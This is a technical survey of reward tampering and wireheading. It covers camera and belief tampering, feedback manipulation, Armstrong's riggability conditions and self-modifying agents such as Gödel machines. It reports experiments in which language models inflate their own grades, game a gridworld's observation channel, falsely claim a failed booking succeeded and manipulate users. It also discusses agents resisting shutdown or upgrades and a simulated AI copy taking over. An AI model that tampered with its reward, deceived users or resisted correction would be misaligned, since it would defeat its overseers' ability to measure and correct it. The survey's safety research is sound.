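Let x be the condition of the floor and c whatever is in front of the camera's lens. The full state of the world is S = (x, c), and the camera outputs an image of c. Placing the photograph in front of the lens changes c but not the rule that turns c into an image, so the measurement is still the same function of S. Only its relation to x has changed, because the image used to vary with the floor and no longer does.

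Everitt and colleagues accept this and define reward-input tampering by how observations relate to the features that matter for the task. As a loose test, they suggest asking what would happen to the observation if someone intervened on such a feature. If someone spilled flour on the floor, an uncovered camera would show it, but a camera with a photograph in front of it would not. As with the memory file, whether this counts as tampering depends on the task. Holding up a photograph would not be tampering if the robot's job were to display photographs to the camera.

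A definition that leaves the task out can therefore misclassify the photograph. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call an action "task-focused" if it affects observations only through the state of the world. Formally, once the new state s′ is known, the action a makes no further difference:

$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s')$$

On this account, an agent wireheads when it chooses an action outside the task-focused set in order to exploit the observation channel. But if the state s′ describes the whole world, it includes the photograph, so holding the photograph in front of the lens counts as task-focused. The definition classifies this as wireheading only if the designer leaves the space in front of the lens out of the state.

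In the Camera Dropbox grid, described in *MONA* (2025), an agent can push blocks either to do its task or to tamper with the camera that monitors it. The agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when the camera detects a block going into the hole. The agent can push a block in front of the camera so that the episode continues and it can earn more than one reward.

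*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem in a tomato garden. An agent waters the plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps onto a square that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every tomato as watered. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that this is a trick and not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler.

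More reward can't answer that question, because the bucket and the sprinkler would both earn the maximum. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a point that parallels Demski's about training. An agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward, a conclusion that no observation can refute.

Leike and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to let an agent learn the reward of states other than the one it is in. For example, it could learn that people don't value standing under a bucket from human preferences or from stories. With several sources of information, the agent can notice that one of them is corrupt and ignore it.

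### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to compute reward from everything the agent has seen and done, not just its latest observation. By Claim 7, if some fixed, deterministic policy reliably does the job, then some history-based reward function avoids the tampering problem. The proof is that the full history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can reward the agent only as long as it has. On the fake-diamond grid, it would reward only an agent that stepped up, stepped right and then stopped.

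Everitt and colleagues say this solution may be impractical, because a designer who already knows the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function would have to detect when the task is done and let the agent work out how to do it. This is difficult if the agent can influence the function's inputs.

The claim also assumes that the agent can't change its history. An embedded agent's history is a file, and an agent that fakes diamonds might also be able to delete the entry "stepped on the fake-diamond square". A history-based function also can't stop the agent from replacing it, because the old function can't penalize the agent once a new one is in use.

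### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard proposed computing reward from the agent's model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness by that belief. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid delusions about them. Watching a film would give him false visual input without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

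In one example, a variable that we can picture as a lamp keeps its state for four steps and is then set to on or off at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the lamp's next state. It can also replace its view of the lamp with anything it likes. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, for an average of 0.875. If it replaces its view, it loses track of the lamp and averages 0.5. The agent gains nothing by faking its view because the score depends on the lamp in its model.

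The example is slightly special, because the agent's whole job is to be right. A cleaning robot might instead earn more the more strongly it believes that the kitchen is clean, which seems to invite wishful thinking. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, prevents one form of it. If h is the history so far and o is the next observation, then

$$\sum_o P(o \mid h)\, P(\text{clean} \mid h, o) = P(\text{clean} \mid h)$$

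Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the kitchen is clean. If it looks, its belief has a 30% chance of rising to 100% and a 70% chance of falling to 0%, so the expected belief is still 30%. If it covers its camera lens, its belief stays at 30%. Sweeping does raise the expected belief, and looking helps the robot decide where to sweep. Covering the lens leaves the belief unchanged only if the robot knows that the camera no longer shows the kitchen. If it mistook a photograph of a clean floor for the floor itself, it would believe that the kitchen was clean.

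Hibbard shows that his agents avoid delusion in two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that if the world is fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. Another limit is that the designer must describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model develops something that matches John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

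### Beliefs the agent can edit

The robot can also access the memory that holds its beliefs. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning agent that gets more reward the more order it believes there is. Instead of tidying up, it can overwrite the stored belief with the one that earns the most reward. It can also replace the subroutine that updates its beliefs with one that always returns that belief.

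The post *agents over cartesian world models* uses notation that distinguishes different edits to an agent. The function "observe" determines what reaches the agent, and "orient" determines how its internal state changes in response. Installing a new subroutine replaces "orient", while overwriting a belief changes the internal state directly.

Majha and colleagues consider it unclear whether exact Bayesian updating would remove the incentive for these edits. The equation above doesn't remove it, because the equation covers beliefs that change in response to evidence, and overwriting a file is not a response to evidence. The incentive depends on which belief the agent counts when it compares plans. Suppose again that the robot gives the kitchen a 30% chance of being clean, and that sweeping would raise this to 95%.

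| Plan | Belief that will be in the file | Belief that today's rule gives for the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the kitchen | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overwrite the belief | 1 | 0.3 |
| Replace the updating rule | 1 | 0.3 |

A robot that maximises the number in the file will edit the file or the rule. A robot that judges plans by the last column will sweep, because its present understanding of the world tells it that editing a file doesn't clean a kitchen. This is the same change that turns a standard agent into a current-reward agent, applied to beliefs. Everitt and colleagues make it when they have the agent score future belief states with the predictive model it has now. (A predictive model is the program that forecasts observations, and the belief state is its summary of the past.)

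The protection depends on the agent choosing its actions by planning in this way. A training algorithm that reinforced whatever raised the number in the file would also reinforce editing the file.

### When the world model changes

A reward function that takes an agent's beliefs as input must be designed for the way the agent encodes them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2. One predictive model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

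Suppose state 1 is a clean kitchen and the robot's reward is the first number. With the first model, a robot that is 90% sure the kitchen is clean earns 0.9. If the second model replaces the first, the same confidence earns 0.1, and the robot can earn more by making the kitchen dirty. The kitchen and the reward function haven't changed, and the robot's beliefs are as accurate as before. The model may have been replaced through tampering or through ordinary further training.

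According to Claim 8, an agent that plans for changes in what it will pursue may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, so that its later self keeps working towards the same thing. The claim assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the agent can also change the reward function, it could accept a new model and adjust the function to match.

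As with a reward function, the same goal could make the agent resist an upgrade. Hibbard identifies a related problem with leaving such decisions to planning. When an agent plans, it evaluates everything with its existing model, so it can't see that another model would predict better. It has to find this out by comparing the models' predictions with what has already happened.

Claim 9 covers the agent that ignores changes in what it will pursue. Under the same two assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model, provided it also plans as if its later selves won't treat later models as evidence about the world.

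Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards can solve reward-input tampering if the reward function interprets the agent's belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent may find belief states that the function misinterprets and rewards too highly. Correct interpretation may be hard in practice, because the belief state can be the internal state of a neural network, whose encoding nobody designed.

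The belief state must also contain what the task is about. Learning only to predict observations doesn't require a model to keep track of anything that no future observation could reveal, such as dirt under a cupboard that the robot will never look beneath. In the fake-diamond grid, predicting observations well does require remembering where the real diamonds are, because the agent sees clearly at the start and can clear its view again by adding a fifth fake.

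### Language models in the same position

Africa and Ting had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, write an answer and then grade it from 0 to 1. In one version of the experiment that grade was the reward, so the models controlled their reward directly. The researchers had first proved a lemma about such cases. If some action always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, then an agent that chooses honest work at any step loses at least 1 − r in expected reward, however well it does afterwards.

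The models learned to give themselves high grades. When Llama summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, measured against reference summaries. With an external grader, accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward. When they determined the reward, the gap was 0.92. The gap was only about 0.20 when self-grades determined the reward for deciding whether film reviews were positive, a task with clearer right and wrong answers.

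In the self-graded version, the reward didn't favour good summaries, so the experiment couldn't show that a model prefers a high grade to a good summary. It does show that models quickly learn to inflate their grades when that is an easy way to earn reward. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so grade inflation didn't always replace doing the task.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, made a text version of the tomato garden and tested four larger models without training them on it. The observed score counts tomatoes that look watered, and the hidden score counts tomatoes that are actually watered. The researchers estimate that the highest possible score is about 55 for the observed score and about 15 for the hidden one.

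| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The scores alone can't show that the models meant to cheat. The prompt gave them the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal or the reward. A model that stepped into the bucket, saw every tomato appear watered and took this for success would have produced the same gap.

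Stating the goal can make a large difference. Another of the tasks is a boat race in which an agent can collect points by moving back and forth on one square. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 in this task, which rose to 21.96 when the researchers told it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told the goal, so an unclear task explains only part of Instruct's failure.

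Çağatan and Zhao also warn that behaviour that looks safe in these tests can come from misunderstanding. In one task, the agent has to cross a square, marked I, that may shut it down. A safe agent doesn't disable the shutdown mechanism. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden score of 41.27, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the I for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it wrote that the item "must have been picked up". Qwen3-235B-Instruct's equal scores in the tomato garden could have a similar explanation, since an agent that hasn't worked out what the bucket does has no reason to step into it.

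## Reward models learned from feedback

For many jobs nobody can write down the intended reward function, so designers train a reward model on people's judgements. The cleaning robot's reward model learns from the owner's ratings. Feedback lets the owner correct the designer's mistakes, but it also makes the robot's reward depend on the owner and the ratings.

### How judgements become a score

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe how it works. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and annotators say which of two answers is better. A reward model then learns to score the preferred answers higher. It treats the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′, given the prompt x, as

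$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then trains to earn high scores. A penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour, because the reward model has learned only from answers like the original ones.

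*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the feedback is stored in a computer's memory, which is part of the agent's environment. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for improper influence on how feedback trains or updates the reward function. In one of their examples, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update.

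The cleaning robot could interfere at four points.

| What the robot edits | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback | Sends the owner last week's photo of a clean kitchen | The measurement |
| The stored data | Turns a saved "bad" into "good" | The measurement at first, and the measurer after the next training run |
| The learned parameters | Overwrites the numbers in the reward model | The measurer |
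| The owner | Persuades the owner that dust doesn't matter | The world, the training data and the future measurer |

The second row shows that a label can depend on when someone applies it. The altered rating is only a false record until the next training run, which makes it part of the rule that scores the robot.

The last row is stranger because one action can change three things. Suppose the robot keeps telling the owner that dust is harmless until the owner stops minding it. If the job is to keep the house as the owner likes it, the robot has changed the world, because the owner's taste is part of what the job is about. It has also changed the training data, since the owner now rates dusty floors "good". A reward model trained on those ratings scores dusty floors highly, so the robot has changed the future measurer too. A search for false records would find nothing, because each rating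 matches what the owner really thought.

### Whose preferences count?

Everitt and colleagues keep the intended reward function fixed, which makes a change in the owner's taste hard to represent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let a single action a affect both θ and the state of the world s:

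$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. Showing them scores -100 by his original standards and +100 by his new ones. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps it gets a higher total by converting him.

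Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences, much as current-reward optimisation would, protects him if he starts out uninterested. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, often allowing the system only to do nothing.

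Treating θ as part of the world doesn't settle which θ to score with. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Bob's numbers might also fit a tutor who gives a bored pupil a taste for reading. The mathematics can therefore show that a system influenced someone, but not whether it should have.

### Models that shape their own feedback

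Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Both behaviors can earn a better rating, the first by misleading the user about the booking and the second by changing what the user wants.

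In another setting, users with a problem such as drug use wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated everyone else appropriately. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe some of the ratings as unrealistic, so these experiments show that such training can produce this behaviour but don't measure how often it does.

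A model can also corrupt a reward model through honest feedback. Hahm and colleagues built a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did.

When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings gave the answer with "AI" the higher score in 77% of such pairs. Further training against that reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. The rankings recorded which answers GPT-4.1 preferred but not why, so the reward model learned to favor the word "AI" when GPT-4.1 had preferred those answers for other reasons.

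The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and the keyword, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. They also distinguish their case from reward tampering, because the influence reinforces an unwanted behaviour instead of maximising reward. In terms of the robot's parts, the measurer changed although nobody falsified a reading or directly edited the learned parameters.

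*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes one technical remedy, in which the agent asks for approval of an action drawn independently of the one it carries out. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the inflated approval goes to some other action, so on average tampering isn't reinforced. Two agents trained this way had tampering rates of 6% and 12%, compared with 18% and 26% for similar agents that asked for approval of the actions they carried out. An agent trained on feedback it couldn't corrupt also had a rate of 6%, so much of the remaining tampering may have been accidental.

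### Armstrong's condition

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why it is harder to keep an agent's learning unbiased when it is learning values than when it is learning facts. An agent that is still learning its values already has some, and these affect whether it wants to learn new ones. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, look for a property that would stop an agent from steering this learning.

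In one example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and whichever parent the child asks first decides which career is "correct". Success is worth 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor one, so the child would prefer the answer "banker".

| What the child believes | Can the child shift the expected answer? | Can the choice of parent change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
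| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | No | Yes, if they disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the first case the learning process is *uninfluenceable*. A fact about the environment fixes the reward function, and asking only reveals that fact. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a history h is

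$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, but they can't change which R goes with which μ.

The second case meets only a weaker condition, *unriggability*, which requires the expected reward function to be the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning in roughly these weaker terms. Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions so that it earns the point if its side loses. A win for white and a win for black are each still rewarded half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier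 than winning.

In the third case the child picks a career by picking which parent to ask. If asking the mother loses the child a point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, even though it already knows her answer, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

An agent can also avoid learning its reward function. In a small grid version, an agent had the information that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning rule gave each career a probability of one half until it asked one of them. It therefore went straight for the banker's money, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the reward function that either parent would have named, it received −0.1, but could have received 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

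### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

One way to meet Armstrong's condition is direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, Θ_*, which it can't observe, and treats everything the owner says or does as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\Theta_* \mid D) \propto P(\Theta_*)\, P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)$$

where D is the owner's feedback, S the state and A the agent's action. The first factor on the right is the prior, the agent's belief before the feedback. The second is the likelihood, which gives the probability of that feedback for each possible goal.

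Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner cares about dust or about clutter. It dusts the room and leaves the clutter. An owner who cares about dust would rate this "good" 90% of the time, and an owner who cares about clutter only 20%. A "good" from the owner therefore raises the probability that the owner cares about dust from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If the robot itself types "good" into the file, the probability stays at 50%, because the word would be there whatever the owner wanted.

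Everitt and colleagues' general result (Claim 4) is that the only instrumental goal a direct-learning agent may have for the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The result needs three assumptions, similar to those behind current-reward optimisation: the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions, it reveals nothing about how the world works, and the reward does not depend on the feedback itself.

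The robot discounted the rating it had forged only because its likelihood accounted for the robot's typing. A common likelihood assumes that people usually choose what serves their goals and sometimes make mistakes, but it doesn't cover ratings typed by a robot. With that likelihood, the robot would treat its own "good" as the owner's and update to 82%. A robot using this model can't correct the error through experience, because it never observes the intended reward. The designer therefore has to get both the prior and the likelihood right in advance.

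Claim 4 also permits unpleasant ways of getting information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. An agent will also ignore a correction it judges uninformative, which is useful if the owner has pressed the wrong button but dangerous if the agent's likelihood function is wrong.

Direct learning is the idea behind assistance games, in which a person knows the goal, an assistant doesn't, and both try to achieve it. Earlier experiments mostly used ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a method that handles about 10⁴⁰⁰, in a version of the building game Minecraft. The heavy computation now looks less prohibitive, but the assistant still depends on a good model of the person. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the further difficulty that an agent with private information may resist being shut down even if its goals match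 the person's.

### Scoring by what would have happened

The other approach avoids having to specify that likelihood. The designer chooses a fixed, harmless policy, π_safe, and the agent works out which reward function the owner's feedback would have produced if it had followed that policy. It then scores the states it actually expects to reach with this counterfactual reward function:

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\, \tilde\Theta_t)$$

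The tilde marks the settings that would have resulted if the agent had followed π_safe. The agent's current actions can't change these counterfactual settings.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour can write one and put it there. If the instruction refers to what *would* have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing about its goal from the note. In the grid experiments, the safe policy was to walk to the mother. A counterfactual agent that already knew her answer went straight to the money and scored 9.9, while an ordinary agent went to ask her and scored 9.5.

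According to Claim 5, under the original three assumptions, a counterfactual agent's only possible instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual version. As with direct learning, the agent therefore still has some incentive to extract information. The agent must also have learned how feedback changes the reward function, and feedback must change it in the same way in the imagined world as in the real one.

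The counterfactual agent can ignore corrections too. Suppose the safe policy is to stay in the charging dock. The real robot breaks a vase, and the owner tells it to keep away from vases. In the imagined world, the robot stayed in the dock and the owner never gave that instruction, so the real robot may disregard it. The agent is most likely to ignore corrections that respond to something it has just done, which are often the most useful ones.

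Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a fallback in which the agent plans as if nobody will change its learning process, so it has no reason to resist a change. If the learning goes wrong, the owner can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

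*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a counterfactual more loosely. It compares how a person's preferences develop under a system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and limits both the total shift and the shift in any one step. This would allow the robot some influence on the owner's taste, but someone still has to choose the baseline and the limits.

### Value reinforcement learning

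In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence about the true utility function, u\*, which gives the real value of each state. In their one-step model, a judge looks at the state and issues the correct reward, but the agent's sensor may distort it before the agent receives it.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts the reward signal that will arrive, including any effect of a distorted sensor. C holds the probabilities of the candidate utility functions, and therefore of the rewards an honest signal would show. To evaluate an action a, the agent averages over states s, rewards r and utility functions u:

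$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

This formula alone doesn't prevent wireheading. Suppose a chess-playing agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to it being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at +1, it will conclude that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always assigns the same values as an ordinary reinforcement learner.

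They therefore allow only actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree about every reward r, in every state s that might result:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

In the lost position with the jammed sensor, B gives a reward of +1 a probability of 1, while C gives it 1/3. The agent may not take that action. For the actions that remain, the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u)$$

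Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Under the constraint, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about u\* in a particular direction, but it can still learn from the reward it actually sees. Everitt and Hutter compare the forbidden actions to opening a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

The rule is attractive because nobody has to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, but it doesn't exclude all of them. In the neutral position, both sets of beliefs give an expected reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes. According to the paper, a sensor that swaps +1 and −1 also passes. But by the paper's own definition, it fails in the lost position, where B would give +1 a probability of 2/3 and C only 1/3. This failure is fortunate because the swap would give losing a value of +1/3.

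In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary agent always distorted its sensor to show the maximum reward. For the constrained agent, under most settings, the rule allowed only actions that left the sensor undistorted. The agent's starting beliefs had to agree with each other whenever the sensor was undistorted, and Everitt and Hutter ensured this by giving the agent two states known to be undistorted. It is still an open question how to do this for a large set of utility functions and how to extend the result to many steps.

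The candidate utility functions might also include one that values a high signal for its own sake. Every reward the agent sees fits that hypothesis, whether or not someone has tampered with the sensor. The model also assumes that the judge always reports the true utility, so it covers interference between the judge and the agent but not an agent that changes the judge's mind.

### Demski's easy and hard problems

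Observation-utility agents solve Demski's easy problem of wireheading, but they need a utility function that designers can specify. In the hard problem, what the agent should maximise depends on what some person values. The agent has only a pointer to the goal, as an address is a pointer to a house. It must pursue the goal the pointer refers to without changing the pointer to refer to an easier one.

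Demski sees value reinforcement learning as an attempt to solve the hard problem. He thinks assistance games solve one aspect of it, if someone can specify goals about the outside world and separate what people want from their mistakes. Another proposal, in which the agent chooses actions that a person would approve of, tries to turn the hard problem into the easy one by using the person as the utility function. Demski sees no single change that would remove all the difficulties of the hard problem, as switching to observation-utility agents does for the easy one. He also divides the delusion box problem into easy and hard versions. Belief-based rewards handle the easy version, but they depend on a model of the world that nobody can make perfect.

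The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* offers a quick test, which is whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected value for the AI. An agent that maximises the owner's future ratings would press it. A direct learner with a good likelihood would not, since ratings from a rewritten owner provide no information about the original goal. The direct learner might still press a button that forced the owner to answer every question truthfully, because under Claim 4 it still has an incentive to seek information.

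One critic of this approach replied that skilful training on human feedback can give an agent good values without any such framework. Demski answered that training examples tend to cover only the failures someone has thought of. A designer might reward an AI for leaving its circuits alone and not notice that this doesn't discourage it from manipulating people.

### An agent inside its own utility function

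The hard problem can return even if the goal is fixed and nobody can edit it. Demski's example is the AI described earlier, which wants to do whatever an idealised society would decide and might have a copy inside the simulation that society runs. The AI is *logically uncertain* about its goal, meaning that the goal follows from facts the AI already has but takes too much computation to work out.

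The AI and its copy run the same program, so they make the same decision in the same situation. If the AI decides to take over whenever it finds itself in such a simulation, it can infer that the copy takes over too, and that the "society's decision" will be whatever the copy finds easiest to satisfy. The AI's decision and the content of its goal are correlated because both depend on the same computation, even though no signal passes from the AI to the imaginary society. Demski calls this influence logical control.

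An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose the society will choose either an easy goal, on which the AI can score 1, or a hard one, on which it can score 0.4. If the copy leaves the society alone, the easy goal has a probability of 0.1, and the AI expects to score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. If the copy takes over, the easy goal is certain, and the AI expects to score 1.

It isn't clear that Armstrong's condition covers this case, because it treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent. Under that assumption, choosing a policy can't by itself be evidence about what the environment contains, but here it can.

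Designers could try to make sure that the imagined society never builds a copy of the AI. Demski would prefer not to make safety depend on what people do, even imaginary ones. For a decision d and a possible utility function U, his suggestion that the AI ignore its influence on its estimate of the goal amounts to this change:

$$\sum_U P(U \mid d)\, U(\text{outcome of } d) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_U P(U)\, U(\text{outcome of } d)$$

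With the probability of the easy goal held at 0.1, taking over is worth no more than leaving the society alone. The copy reasons the same way, so it has no reason to take over either.

The proposal resembles causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice would be evidence for, and this gives the AI an incentive to take over. The proposal also resembles designs that make an agent indifferent to certain effects of its actions, such as one in which the agent plans as if its reward function will never change.

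Demski connects these ideas through *direction of fit*. An agent should change its beliefs to fit the world and change the world to fit its goals. If the robot finds dirt in a kitchen it believed was clean, it should change the belief, and if it wants the kitchen clean, it should clean it. An agent's estimate of its own goal is awkward because it is a belief *about* a goal. The estimate should fit the facts about what the owner or the society wants, and an agent that makes those facts more convenient has reversed the direction of fit.

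Demski takes the link to decision theory from Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, which argues that rational standards for beliefs differ from those for acts. Suppose the owner would give the robot a better camera if it believed that the cellar was clean. Adopting the belief might be a useful act, and the camera might lead to many more true beliefs, but neither benefit is evidence that the cellar is clean.

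If this is right, causal reasoning, indifference, stable pointers to values and an agent's willingness to accept correction may all be closely related. Demski calls the picture "a little too clean, and likely badly wrong in some respect". He expects several of these concepts to turn out to be distinct on closer examination.

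## Weights and code: the agent that rewrites itself

An agent that can write to files may be able to overwrite the weights and programs that determine what it does next. Self-modification is when an agent changes its own code, weights, policy or goals. One version of the agent decides on the change and a different version acts afterwards, so it matters which version judges whether the change is an improvement. In the Gödel machine, after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is named, the earlier version makes that judgement.

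### Rewriting only with a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own starting software and its utility function u, which scores how well the machine can expect to do over the rest of its life. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function.) The search is for a replacement program together with a proof that

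$$u(\text{switch to the replacement at time } t_1) > u(\text{carry on as before at time } t_1)$$

Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the replacement, which can rewrite almost everything in storage, including the proof searcher. The only exceptions are a few items reserved by the hardware, such as the clock.

If the machine keeps its current code, it goes on searching for better rewrites, so it makes a rewrite only if it can prove that doing so is better than waiting for another one. The proof must also account for any later rewrites that the first one leads to. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is the best one available to it. In a looser version of the design, the machine accepts any change that it can prove won't make things worse.

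The machine may replace even its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Suppose the cleaning robot's utility function values clean floors but takes an hour to calculate. A faster function that ranks plans in the same order could pass this test, because it would leave more time for sweeping. A function that gives every floor the maximum score would fail, because the robot would then have no reason to sweep, and the old function gives dirty floors a low score.

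In Schmidhuber's typical example, the utility function u adds up reward signals that arrive from outside, and Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine would still use their delusion box. Schmidhuber also describes environments in which the machine does best by "becoming dumb". If it gets the most reward by triggering a pleasure centre as fast as possible, forever, it may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, because the extra computation only slows it down.

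The machine will also miss some good rewrites. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even a machine with unlimited time must pass up some improvements. A real machine, with limited time, would also miss improvements whose proofs are very long.

The machine can't always inspect itself, either, because some parts of its memory, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change when a program reads them. Schmidhuber has the machine check first whether reading an item would alter it. If so, the machine can sometimes work out the value by analysing its own code instead.

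### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, leave out the search for proofs and ask what a perfectly rational agent would do if it could rewrite itself at every step. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects what the agent will be at the next step. In the policy version, the agent selects its next policy directly. In the utility version, it selects its next utility function, and its next policy is whatever is best according to that function.

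The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers, although the agent still can't select every policy. Each policy chooses the next policy by name, as well as the next move, and there are always more policies than names. The model also covers accidental changes to the agent's future policy, such as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

Whether the agent wants to rewrite itself depends on how it values its options. Let u_t be the utility function it has now, h_k the history of its actions in the world and its observations up to step k, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The three value functions are

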